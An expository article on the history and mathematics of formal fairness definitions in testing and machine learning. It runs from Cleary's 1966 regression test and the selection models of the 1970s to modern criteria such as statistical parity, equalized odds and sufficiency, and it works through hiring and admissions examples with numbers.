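# Formal definitions of fairness in testing and machine learning since the 1960s, and which of them can hold together

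## Scores, outcomes, groups and base rates

Formal fairness criteria are mathematical conditions for saying that a test or predictive model treats groups of people fairly. Since the 1960s, statisticians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have proposed dozens of them for the entrance exams, hiring tests, credit scores and risk scores that universities, employers, lenders and courts rely on. Once US law banned discrimination by race and sex in hiring, people needed a way to tell whether a score was discriminatory. Nearly all the criteria compare the same few quantities between groups, but they differ in which ones must be equal.

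### What the criteria compare

The outcome (Y) is what the test or model tries to predict, such as whether an applicant would succeed in a job or whether a defendant would be rearrested. In the simplest case it takes two values, 1 for the "positive" outcome and 0 for the "negative" one. Testing specialists call the outcome "the criterion", but "outcome" is less likely to be confused with a fairness criterion.

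The score (S) is the number that a test or model gives a person before anyone knows the outcome. It may be a count of right answers, but people often read it as a probability. A score of 0.7 then means that 7 in 10 of the people with that score have a positive outcome. This rate describes those people as a whole, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) warns that it can't be used to tell how any one of them will turn out.

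The decision (D) is the yes or no that follows. Usually the decision maker picks a threshold, which testers call a cut score, and says yes to everyone at or above it. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the score is an accurate probability and a bad hire does as much harm as turning away a good applicant, a threshold of one half minimizes the expected harm. If bad hires do more harm, the threshold should be higher.

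The group (G) is the population a person belongs to for the comparison, such as a race or a sex. Most of the literature works with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes software for computing these criteria, keeps to that setting partly because researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate fairness across more than two groups. Mathematically, G can take more than two values, including one for every combination of race and sex.

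A model can fail a group criterion without using G as an input. Removing G can still leave information about it in the other inputs. For example, many features that each correlate weakly with sex, such as the websites a person visits, can together predict it quite accurately.

The last quantity is the base rate, the share of a group whose outcome is positive. It is calculated among the people the model scores, who may differ greatly from the group at large. If a job advert reaches the best-qualified members of one group and a random sample of another, the two pools of applicants will have different base rates even if the wider populations are identical. Measurement can also create a difference. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rearrest, which is often used as a proxy for crime. If the police are more likely to arrest members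 of one group for the same offence, that group will have a higher base rate in the data. The cause of the difference doesn't change the mathematics of the fairness criteria, but it may affect what one should conclude from it.

### Why a test is a kind of model

A written hiring test is mathematically similar to a machine-learning model. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) sets out the correspondence. A test question corresponds to a feature (an input variable of the model), a person's answer to the value of that feature for that person, and the test score to the model's output. Scoring a test usually amounts to using a simple linear model, because the examiner adds up the points for each question, perhaps giving some questions more weight. A 40-question test with one point per question is a linear model with 40 features, each with a weight of one.

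In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) trained a loan model on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. They turned each applicant's 20 attributes into 48 features and fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. One applicant, whom they call Alice, wanted 1,567 Deutschmarks to buy a television. The model estimated an 88% probability that her credit was good, so S = 0.88. This was above the threshold, so D = 1. The dataset lists her credit as good, so Y = 1. An exam board could describe a candidate with the same three symbols, so a fairness criterion written for tests usually carries over to models with little change.

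### A hiring example and its confusion table

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job. If hired, 500 applicants in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would succeed, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. Under rule 1, the employer gives everyone a test and applies a cut score. In both groups, this selects 80% of the applicants who would succeed and 20% of those who would not.

Each applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on the decision and the outcome. Statisticians call the layout a confusion table or confusion matrix.

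| | Would succeed (Y = 1) | Would not succeed (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, selected (D = 1) | 400 true positives | 100 false positives | 500 |
| Group 1, rejected (D = 0) | 100 false negatives | 400 true negatives | 500 |
| Group 2, selected (D = 1) | 160 true positives | 160 false positives | 320 |
| Group 2, rejected (D = 0) | 40 false negatives | 640 true negatives | 680 |

One can calculate rates from this table by column or by row. Reading by column means fixing the outcome and asking how often the decision was yes. Among applicants who would succeed, the share the employer selected is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the share it rejected is the false-negative rate (FNR), which equals one minus the TPR. Among applicants who would not succeed, the share the employer selected is the false-positive rate (FPR).

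Reading by row gives outcome rates among applicants who received the same decision. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who would succeed. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of rejected applicants who would have succeeded. The selection rate is calculated without using the outcome.

| Rate | Out of whom | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All applicants | 50% | 32% |
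| TPR | Those who would succeed | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | Those who would not | 20% | 20% |
| PPV | Those selected | 80% | 50% |
| FOR | Those rejected | 20% | about 6% |

In symbols, the TPR is P(D = 1 | Y = 1) and the PPV is P(Y = 1 | D = 1). They differ only in which event comes after the bar, but a rule can equalize one across groups without equalizing the other. Rule 1 has the same error rates in both groups, yet four in five of its hires from group 1 succeed and only half of its hires from group 2 do, because group 2 contains four times as many applicants who would fail as applicants who would succeed. Hiring 20% of the 800 who would fail yields 160 bad hires, as many as the good hires that come from hiring 80% of the 200 who would succeed.

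Two identities tie the rates together. Write p for a group's base rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

PPV = TPR × p ÷ selection rate

For group 2, the selection rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the positive predictive value is 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. When TPR and FPR are fixed, both values depend only on the base rate.

Even reference works mix up rows and columns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false-positive rate as the proportion of positive predictions that are wrong. That quantity is one minus the PPV, and under rule 1 it is 20% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, gives "sensitivity", normally another name for the TPR, the definition of the PPV. Rule 1 has the same false-positive rate and the same TPR in both groups, but anyone using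 these definitions would conclude that the rates differ.

Which error hurts the person being judged also depends on what "positive" means. In hiring and lending, the positive decision is the one people want, so the false negative is the error that hurts the applicant. Risk tools for courts usually label rearrest as Y = 1 and detention as D = 1, so the harmful error is the false positive, which means detaining someone who would not have been rearrested.

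A real employer could not fill in the whole table, because it learns how its hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. It can calculate the selection rate and the PPV from its own records. The TPR, the FPR and the FOR all require outcomes for rejected applicants, which someone has to estimate. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in pretrial release and in lending, where a bank cannot see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The setup also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. This assumption fails if, for instance, a school predicts that a student will drop out and then gives the student extra help.

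### Three families of criteria

Barocas and colleagues reduce the dozens of proposed criteria to essentially three.

- Statistical parity, or independence, requires the score or decision to have the same distribution in every group, which for decisions means equal selection rates.
- Error-rate parity, also known as separation or equalized odds, requires the score or decision to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, which for decisions means equal TPRs and equal FPRs.
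- Sufficiency requires the outcome to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same score or decision, which for decisions means equal PPVs and equal FORs.

Rule 1 meets error-rate parity exactly, at 80% and 20% in both groups. It fails statistical parity, since it selects 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. It also fails sufficiency on both rows of the table. Hires from group 2 are less likely to work out than hires from group 1, and rejected applicants from group 1 are more than three times as likely as those from group 2 to have been worth hiring. The employer cannot adjust the rule so that all three hold, because the families generally conflict when base rates differ.

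Applicants and employers care about different rates. An applicant who would do the job well wants to know the chance that people like her get hired, which is calculated within a column of the table. An employer looking at the people it has selected wants to know how many of them will do the job well, which is calculated within a row. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that error-rate parity is closer to the viewpoint of the people being evaluated, and sufficiency to that of the decision maker.

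Two of the families have weaker, one-sided forms. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs, and predictive parity requires only equal PPVs. A model can satisfy these and fail the full versions. Verma and Rubin compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women in their loan data, counting good credit as the positive outcome. The TPR was 86% for both groups. The PPV was 73% for men and 74% for women, which they treated as equal. But the model approved 81% of the men and 75% of the women, and its FPR was 70% for men and 55% for women, so it wrongly approved men with bad credit more often than women with bad credit. The model therefore satisfied equal opportunity and predictive parity but failed statistical parity and error-rate parity. Anyone who checks these criteria on real data has to judge, as Verma and Rubin did with the PPVs, how close two rates must be to count as equal.

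### Properties of a score and properties of its use

Rule 1's decisions meet error-rate parity, but the test behind them may not. Suppose the test sorts applicants into high, middle and low bands, and the employer selects the top two. Of the 500 applicants in group 1 who would succeed, 250 are in the high band, 150 in the middle and 100 in the low. Of the 200 in group 2, the numbers are 60, 100 and 40. The TPR is therefore 80% in both groups, as under rule 1. If the employer then has fewer vacancies and selects only the high band, the TPR falls to 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. Parity no longer holds, although the test and the applicants are the same.

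A score satisfies error-rate parity if its true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups at every threshold. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) defines statistical parity for scores in the same way, using selection rates instead of error rates. If a score meets either condition, any decision rule that applies one common threshold to it meets that condition too. This is no longer guaranteed if the employer sets a different threshold for each group.

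Even if a score satisfies sufficiency, so that each score value has the same success rate in both groups, a common threshold can produce unequal PPVs. This can happen when the selected members of one group cluster just above the threshold while those of the other score far above it.

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, some testing researchers treated fairness as a property of the test itself, and others as a property of how an institution uses the test. The disagreement may partly reflect who needs to assess fairness. A test publisher does not know in advance which populations will take the test or how many places each college will have to offer, so it needs a property that holds at any cut score. An employer that has already set its cut score can check its own decisions.

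## Fairness as equal prediction: the test-bias definitions of the 1960s

Psychologists wrote the first formal definitions of test fairness in the mid-1960s, just after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gave American employers and colleges a legal reason to want them. The Act banned racial discrimination in hiring (Title VII) and in programmes that receive federal money, which include most universities (Title VI). Black applicants scored lower on average than white applicants on many of the tests these institutions used, and it was unclear whether using such a test counted as discrimination.

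A dispute in Chicago had made the question urgent while Congress was still debating the bill. In 1963 Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job finding faults in television sets at Motorola, took a short general ability test, and the company did not hire him. He complained to the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission. Early in 1964 its hearing examiner ordered Motorola to stop using the test, ruling that it was unfair to people from disadvantaged backgrounds. Some senators feared that federal officials would use the new law to ban tests, so Congress added a clause that lets employers use a "professionally developed ability test" if they do not design, intend or use it to discriminate. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the finding against Motorola in 1966 for lack of evidence. The Act didn't explain how to tell whether an employer was using a test to discriminate.

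Some employers also doubted the tests. In 1968 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights described a store chain that dropped its usual testing procedures and hired a Black applicant after one test and an interview. He became the chain's first Black store manager, and an executive admitted that the usual tests would probably have kept him out. The next year the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, defenders of testing worried that alternatives such as interviews would allow more subjective bias.

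A gap in average scores between groups could not settle whether a test was biased. Anne Anastasi had argued in the 1961 edition of her textbook *Psychological Testing* that one cannot tell from a score what caused the behaviour it reflects. If bad schools leave one group worse at arithmetic, an accurate arithmetic test will give that group lower scores. Researchers therefore turned to how well people with a given score went on to perform, which they could check.

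### Equal chances of success, equal chances of being hired

In 1966, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of being hired for it. This definition is permissive. An employer that hired everybody would satisfy it, and so would one that preferred weak applicants to strong ones, as long as equally promising applicants had the same chance of being hired.

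Guion's definition is difficult to apply because nobody can observe a probability of success. An employer can see whether a new hire succeeded but, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out, it needs a statistical model to estimate how likely success was at the time of hiring. The estimate depends on what information the model uses. Suppose two applicants both score 60 on a test, and 70% of past hires with that score succeeded. A model that uses only the test score gives them equal chances. But suppose that, among those past hires, 80% of those with good school grades succeeded and only 60% of those with poor grades. If one applicant has good grades and the other has poor grades, a model that includes grades gives them different chances, and an employer that hires only the applicant with good grades no longer violates Guion's definition.

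### Cleary's regression test

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT college entrance test, proposed a definition of bias that she could check against data. She and Thomas Hilton had already looked for individual questions that were unusually hard for one group. They concluded that any discrimination in the preliminary SAT came from the test as a whole, not from particular questions. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) therefore judged the whole test by its predictions. She defined a test as biased for members of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them.

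To apply this definition, researchers take students who have finished some college courses and fit a regression line, the straight line that best predicts their grades from their test scores. This is called the common line because it uses students from all groups. Each student's error is the actual grade minus the grade on the line. The test is unbiased for a group if the group's errors average zero at both low and high scores. It overpredicts the group's grades if they are consistently below the line, and underpredicts them if they are consistently above it. Researchers can also fit a separate line for each group and check whether the lines coincide.

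Suppose the common line predicts a grade equal to the SAT score divided by 200, so that a score of 500 predicts 2.5 on the four-point scale. Group 1 averages 550 on the test and group 2 averages 450. If, at every score, students in both groups earn the predicted grade on average, the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, despite the 100-point gap between the groups' average scores.

Suppose instead that the groups are equally large and have the same spread of scores, but group 2 earns grades 0.2 above the common line at every score and group 1 earns grades 0.2 below it. The test underpredicts for group 2, even though the average scores are identical. A college that requires a predicted grade of 2.5 will set its cutoff at 500. It will reject a member of group 2 with a score of 470, who could expect a grade of 2.55, and admit a member of group 1 with a score of 510, who could expect 2.35.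 Cleary noted that people might call a biased test "unfair" particularly when the prediction was too low, as it is for group 2 here.

Prediction errors must average zero across all students, so overprediction for one group always comes with underprediction for another, though the amounts can be very unequal. If group 2 makes up 5% of the students, the common line runs close to group 1's own line, and the average error is 19 times as large for group 2 as for group 1.

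Most earlier researchers had compared correlations, which measure how closely grades follow scores within each group. Kallingal (1970), in *Differential Validities of Selected Variables in the Prediction of College Success*, explained that this was not enough because two groups can have the same correlation but different regression lines. In the example of underprediction, adding 0.4 to every grade in group 2 separates the lines without changing the correlation.

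### Three integrated colleges

Cleary was checking a claim by Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin. They had reported in 1963 that Black students at integrated colleges did far better than their SAT scores would suggest, which would mean that the test underpredicted their performance. But they lacked complete records for many students, and they gave grades from every college the same weight. Abler students may have gone to more selective colleges, where good grades were harder to get, and this would hide some of the relationship between scores and grades.

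Cleary avoided that last problem by comparing students within the same college, but she struggled to find colleges with enough Black students. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate the number on their campus, and at some colleges a count showed there were too few for the analysis. She ended up with two state-supported colleges in the east and one college in the southwest. One eastern college had about 5,000 male students, and the other had about 10,000 full-time students, 148 of them Black.

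Most colleges kept no record of race. At the two eastern ones, two people judged from identification photographs which students were Black. At the smaller college they worked independently, a third judge looked at the cases they disagreed on, and Cleary classified a student as white if the judges still could not agree. She then checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organization. Five students whom the judges had classified as Black were not on the list, and the judges had missed one student who was. After looking at the photographs again, she reclassified that student as Black and left the other five unchanged. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that she also got racial data from an admissions office, presumably at the third college.

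According to Kallingal, Cleary compared all the Black students at each college with a random sample of white students and with a second white sample matched on curriculum and class year. The matching mattered because some courses are graded more strictly than others, so the same grade could stand for different levels of performance if Black and white students took different courses. She predicted college grades from verbal and mathematical SAT scores, then added high-school grades or class rank, and tested whether the groups' regressions had the same slope and intercept.

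Cleary found no significant difference between the regressions at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college they differed significantly, and the common line overpredicted the grades of Black students. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at one of the three colleges. Adding high-school record as a predictor made the overprediction larger. According to Kallingal, Cleary's explanation was that many of the students may have come from schools that were only partly integrated, so the same high-school grade did not mean the same thing.

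This is decent evidence against a large underprediction at those colleges, but weak evidence that the lines were exactly equal. If grades scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average error for 148 students has a standard error of about 0.05, so a significance test could easily miss a consistent error of less than a tenth of a grade point. Cleary drew no general conclusion, because three colleges could not represent the full range of colleges in the United States.

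### Later evidence on the SAT

Larger studies have mostly found overprediction. In *Test Bias*, a follow-up to Cleary's study with the same main title, Temp (1971) compared Black and white students at 13 integrated institutions, looking especially for underprediction. Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, reviewed both studies and others in *Bias in Selection* and wrote that a minority regression line parallel to the majority's and above it was "very rare". Kallingal had expected to find one at Michigan State University, on the theory that Black students would develop quickly in a richer environment than their schools had offered. But among more than 200 Black students who had lasted nearly two years there, the common line slightly overpredicted grades. Aptitude tests explained 28% of the variation in overall grades in both groups, so the correlations were equal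 even though the regression lines differed.

The most recent large national figures come from the College Board, which owns the SAT. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) analysed 223,858 students at 171 colleges, including 16,004 Black students. They fitted one regression to all students at each college and averaged the prediction errors by group. SAT scores tended to overpredict the first-year grades of underrepresented minority students. Black students averaged 1,076 on the SAT and 2.68 in first-year grades, against 1,206 and 3.12 for white students. The test predicted only part of that gap in grades. Earlier research they reviewed found that overprediction was often worse when colleges used high-school grades alone, which fits what Cleary found in the southwest.

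In the same data, SAT scores underpredict women's grades by 0.10 to 0.13 of a grade point, so the SAT is biased against women by Cleary's definition. This result gets much less attention than the one for race, although women made up more than half of the sample.

The size of the error also depends on the college. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) compared 29,734 Black and 304,372 white students across 247 samples and found more variation between samples than statistical artefacts could explain. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores at several of the most selective colleges did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds.

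Nobody has established why overprediction happens. Marini and colleagues list possible causes, including measurement error, differences in students' experience of college, and the quality of their early schooling. Schooling seems somewhat plausible. Among students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and attended the City University of New York, prediction did not differ by race within the same high school once school characteristics were taken into account. Overprediction was instead associated with the share of Black and Hispanic students at the school.

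### Equal risk at the cutoff

Cleary's definition concerns average grades, but an employer may only care whether a person meets some minimum standard. Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass published a rule for that situation in 1971. Cole treats their rule as a way to apply Guion's definition. The employer chooses the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70%, and sets each group's cutoff at the score where applicants from that group have that chance.

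The calculation uses the standard error of estimate, which measures how widely actual outcomes scatter around the regression line. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a person whose predicted outcome is half a standard error above the pass mark has about a 70% chance of passing. The cutoff is the test score that gives this prediction.

Even if the earlier line, which divides the SAT score by 200, fits both groups, Einhorn and Bass's rule can require different cutoffs. In this example, the pass mark is a grade of 2.0. If the standard error is 0.4 in group 1, the predicted grade at the cutoff has to be 2.2, which means a score of 440. If it is 0.8 in group 2, the predicted grade has to be 2.4, which means 480. Cleary would find no bias, because the same line fits both groups. But a single cutoff of 460 would violate Einhorn and Bass's rule, because at that score a member of group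 1 has a 77% chance of passing and a member of group 2 only 65%.

The chances have to match only at the cutoff, so they can differ at a score of 600, where they are about 99% and 89%. If the estimates are right, the rule still meets Guion's definition, because the employer accepts everyone whose chance is at least 70% and rejects everyone else, whatever their group.

Cole objected that the rule penalizes a group for the employer's failure to predict its performance well. Members of group 2 need 40 more points only because the test predicts their grades less precisely. Less precise prediction raises the cutoff when the required chance of success is above one half and lowers it when the required chance is below one half. Cleary's approach has a similar drawback, since a test that predicts poorly in one group tends to have a flatter regression line there, so fewer of its members have high predicted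 grades. In one of Cole's worked cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 16 of the minority applicants could succeed, but both selection by the groups' own regression lines and Einhorn and Bass's rule admit no minority applicants.

### When the grades may be biased too

All of these definitions assume that the outcome measure is sound. Robert Thorndike complained that the discussion had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" outcome. He and Richard Darlington each published an alternative to Cleary's definition in 1971.

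Cleary's method cannot detect an error that the test shares with the grades. Take a student whose ability merits a score of 600 and a grade of 3.0. Suppose the test marks members of her group down by 60 points and her professors mark them down by 0.3. She gets 540 and 2.7, which is exactly on the line, so the test looks unbiased. If the test marks her down by only 30 points, she gets 570 and the line predicts 2.85, above her actual 2.7, so the test appears biased in her favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the overprediction results arise because the SAT is biased, but less so than college grades.

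The usual reply to charges of test bias was that tests measure a disadvantage society has already created. Kallingal quotes a comparison with thermometers, in which the people of Bismarck, North Dakota, would be wrong to call theirs biased because it showed −11°F on a day when Miami had 83°F. He also quotes the psychologist David Ausubel, who wrote in 1963 that if a deprived child scores badly, the unfairness lies in the social order and not in the test. This is a good answer to anyone who infers bias from a gap in average scores, and it agrees with Anastasi, but it doesn't answer Thorndike. We can check a thermometer against the freezing point of water, but Cleary could check the SAT only against grades, and whether grades were fair was part of the dispute.

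In his own study, Kallingal used overall grades and a second outcome based only on objective test scores in basic college courses, which leaves less room for a professor's prejudice. The groups' equations still differed only slightly, with lower predictions for Black students. But the course tests could easily share whatever faults the aptitude tests had.

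## The selection models of 1971 to 1976 and the first incompatibility proofs

Thorndike objected to Cleary's definition because it relies on the outcome measure, and also because a test can satisfy it while the college using the test turns away most of the people in one group who would have done well. Cole worked through one of Thorndike's cases with numbers. A college has 100 places for 100 minority and 400 majority applicants, and one regression line fits both groups. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. If the college uses a single cutoff to fill its places, it admits 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority applicants. Among applicants who would succeed, a minority applicant then has about a 10% chance of admission and a majority applicant has about a 37% chance.

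This happens because the test predicts imperfectly. In both groups, people who score one standard deviation higher on the test perform only half a standard deviation better on average. The minority applicants perform, on average, half a standard deviation worse than the majority. For one line to fit both groups, the minority applicants' average test score has to be a full standard deviation lower. The college applies its cutoff to the test scores, where the gap is twice as wide as the gap in performance.

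Between 1971 and 1976 researchers proposed several other ways to set cutoffs, and they soon found that the proposals contradicted one another.

### Thorndike: selection in proportion to success

In 1971 Thorndike proposed that an institution should select from each group in proportion to the share of that group who would succeed. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), this ratio must be the same in every group:

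selected ÷ successful = (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN)

Here "successful" covers everyone who would succeed if selected, including people the institution rejects. In Cole's case, the college would admit 13.3% of the minority applicants and 21.6% of the majority applicants. The minority's rate is 62% of the majority's, which matches the ratio of their success rates.

Rule 1, the hiring rule with equal error rates in both groups, fails this condition. It selects 500 people from group 1, where 500 would succeed, and 320 from group 2, where 200 would succeed, so the ratios of people selected to people who would succeed are 1.0 and 1.6. To comply while still hiring 500 people from group 1, the employer would have to hire only 200 from group 2. Replacing rule 1 with Thorndike's model would therefore hurt the group with the lower success rate, although the model helps that group in Cole's case.

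The model is also sensitive to what counts as success. In Cole's case, a successful student is one who performs better than the average majority applicant. If the college instead set the pass mark one standard deviation above that average, the minority's success rate would fall from 62% to 42% of the majority's, and the model would allow a much wider gap in admissions. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance vary, any gap in selection rates will satisfy the model at some pass mark. This is a serious weakness, because an institution accused of unfairness could redefine success instead of changing its admissions. The note proposes tying the pass mark to the number of places. If a college can admit 20% of all applicants, "acceptable" performance is the level that 20% of all applicants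 could reach.

### Cole and Linn: equal true-positive rates or equal success among those selected

Cole argued that fairness is owed mainly to applicants who could succeed. Under her "equal opportunity model", published as a journal article in 1973, they must have the same chance of selection in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1) is equal across groups

Computer scientists now call this criterion equal opportunity, and rule 1 meets it with a TPR of 80% in both groups. In Cole's admissions case, it requires the college to admit 16.4% of the minority applicants and about 21% of the majority applicants. An applicant who would succeed then has about a 32% chance of admission in either group.

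Cole's model reverses the penalty for poor prediction that she had criticized in Cleary's approach and Einhorn and Bass's rule. If a test predicts badly in one group, many of its members who would succeed get low scores, so the institution has to admit more of the group to reach them. Cole thought the institution should bear this burden because it chooses the test. Her model admits 17 of the 100 minority applicants, while the older rules admitted none.

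The loss to the institution looks small. In the case with one regression line, the share of admitted students who succeed falls from about 76% to 75%, and the largest drop in Cole's five cases is from 88% to 81%. But the groups' success rates differ more. When the college equalizes the TPRs in the one-line case, about 78% of the majority students it admits succeed, compared with 61% of the minority students. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, raised a similar worry about Thorndike's model. Lewis worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, which put new air traffic controllers through a pass-or-fail training programme. If minority trainees start with a lower chance of success, more of them will drop out or fail, and the employer may face a new complaint of discrimination.

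Robert Linn described a condition in 1973 that would prevent this, though he didn't advocate it. The people selected from each group must be equally likely to succeed:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is equal across groups

This is predictive parity, which rule 1 fails with PPVs of 80% and 50%.

Linn's condition equalizes the average chance of success among everyone above the cutoff. It is easily confused with Einhorn and Bass's rule, which equalizes the chance of success at the cutoff itself. With a single cutoff in Cole's one-line case, an applicant at the cutoff has a 66% chance of success in either group, but about 74% of the admitted minority students and 76% of the admitted majority students succeed, because the minority students' scores cluster closer to the cutoff. To make these percentages equal, the college would have to raise the minority's cutoff and admit even fewer than 4.5%. According to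 Hutchinson and Mitchell, Linn seems to have misattributed the condition to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass. Lewis also credits Einhorn and Bass with it, and credits Darlington with equal TPRs.

### The identity that links the three models

All three models use the same cells of the confusion table, as Lewis's presentation makes clear. A single line of algebra connects them:

TP ÷ (TP + FN) = [TP ÷ (TP + FP)] × [(TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN)]

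or, in words,

TPR = PPV × (selected ÷ successful)

If two of these quantities are equal across groups, the third must be too. A selection rule can therefore satisfy none, one or all three of the models, but never exactly two. Under rule 1, the identity reads 0.8 = 0.8 × 1.0 for group 1 and 0.8 = 0.5 × 1.6 for group 2. The rule satisfies Cole's model but fails Thorndike's and Linn's by amounts that cancel out.

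All three can hold when base rates differ. Suppose the employer kept its decisions for group 1 but hired 200 people from group 2, of whom 160 would succeed. Both groups would then have a TPR of 80%, a PPV of 80% and a ratio of 1.0. But the employer would hire only 5% of the people in group 2 who would fail, against 20% in group 1. To do this, it would need a test that predicts better in group 2 than the test behind rule 1 does.

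An employer that can only move its cutoffs will rarely satisfy more than one model at once. With two groups and a fixed number of vacancies, choosing one group's cutoff determines the other's. Once the employer has set the cutoffs to satisfy one model, it has nothing left to adjust for the others. Cole's calculations work this way, which is why each model gives her college a different pair of cutoffs.

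### Jones: predicted standing against actual standing

In 1973, Marshall Jones instead compared each group's standing in the predictions with its standing in the outcomes. Hutchinson and Mitchell call such criteria "non-comparative" because one can check them for a single group without calculating the same quantity for another.

A test is "mean fair" to a group if the group's average predicted outcome equals its average actual outcome. This is weaker than Cleary's definition. A test that overpredicts for a group's high scorers and underpredicts for its low scorers can still be mean fair if the errors cancel out.

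This can be applied to rule 1 by treating the pass or fail result as the only information about an applicant. Of the 820 people who pass, 560 would succeed, or 68%. Of the 1,180 who fail, 140 would succeed, or 12%. An employer that used these percentages to predict success in both groups would predict a 40% success rate in group 1, where the true rate is 50%, and a 30% rate in group 2, where it is 20%. The predictions are therefore not mean fair to either group.

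Jones also proposed ranking all candidates twice, by score and by actual performance. A test is fair to a group "at position n" if the group has the same share of the top n places in both rankings. His "general standard" requires this for every n.

Rule 1 puts 820 people in its top category, including 320 from group 2. A ranking by outcome would fill those 820 places with the 700 people who would succeed, 200 of them from group 2, and 120 of the 1,300 who would fail. If we choose those 120 at random, about 74 come from group 2, which gives the group about 274 places in total. The test result gives it 320, so by this measure the test is too favourable to group 2.

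Jones's condition implies Thorndike's when n is the number of people who would succeed. Being fair at position n then means that the number selected from each group equals the number in that group who would succeed, so Thorndike's ratio is 1 in every group.

### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary's definition is hard to compare directly with Thorndike's because Cleary's concerns prediction errors and Thorndike's concerns numbers of people. Darlington made them comparable in 1971 by writing both as statements about correlations, and he added two more definitions in the same form.

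If the group is coded as a number, such as 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the correlation between group and score (x) measures how far apart the groups' average scores are, relative to the overall spread. Darlington asked how large x may be in a fair test, given the correlation between group and outcome (g) and the correlation between score and outcome (v).

The derivations are short if every variable is on a standard scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

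- **Equal prediction (Cleary).** The best straight-line prediction of the outcome is v times the score. The error, Y − vS, must be uncorrelated with group. Its correlation with group is proportional to g − vx, so x = g ÷ v.
- **Equal gaps (Thorndike).** The groups must differ by as much on the test as in the outcome, so x = g.
- **Equal scores for equal outcomes.** This reverses Cleary's regression and predicts the score from the outcome. The error, S − vY, must be uncorrelated with group, so x = gv.
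- **No group difference.** Group and score must be uncorrelated, so x = 0.

Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2. The permitted correlation between group and score then depends on how well the test predicts:

| Definition | Permitted x | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction | g ÷ v | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Equal gaps | g | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Equal scores for equal outcomes | gv | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
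| No group difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only when g ÷ v = g, or g(1 − v) = 0. Either g is zero and group and outcome are uncorrelated, or v is one and the test predicts perfectly. Thorndike's definition agrees with the one requiring equal scores for equal outcomes under the same condition. The fourth definition agrees with the others only when g is zero, because even a perfect test must show a group difference if the groups' outcomes differ.

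Thorndike had written that his view of fairness and one based on individual predictions "will always be in conflict". Darlington's proof allows two exceptions, but neither helps much in practice. Real tests are far from perfect. The aptitude tests in Kallingal's study correlated at about 0.53 with college grades, so the column for v = 0.5 is the realistic one.

The table also shows that, oddly, under equal prediction, the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores may correlate with group. If v falls below 0.2 in this example, no test can satisfy the definition, because x would have to be greater than 1. Under equal scores for equal outcomes, a worse test's scores must correlate less with group. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the other two, √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Darlington saw this as a compromise, and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson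 and Mitchell point out that the formula x = g × v^λ covers all three definitions, with λ equal to −1, 0 or 1, and that other values of λ would give other compromises.

Darlington gave a causal argument for equal scores for equal outcomes. If ability determines the test score, a person's group should have no further effect on the score once we know their ability. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected in 1976 that these studies use an outcome other than ability, usually something like grades four years later, which can't have caused a score on an entrance exam.

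### When correlations match the modern criteria

Three of Darlington's definitions resemble modern criteria. Equal prediction is close to sufficiency, equal scores for equal outcomes to error-rate parity, and no group difference to statistical parity. Cole saw part of this resemblance at the time, noting that her equal opportunity model satisfies x = gv. Thorndike's definition has no common modern counterpart.

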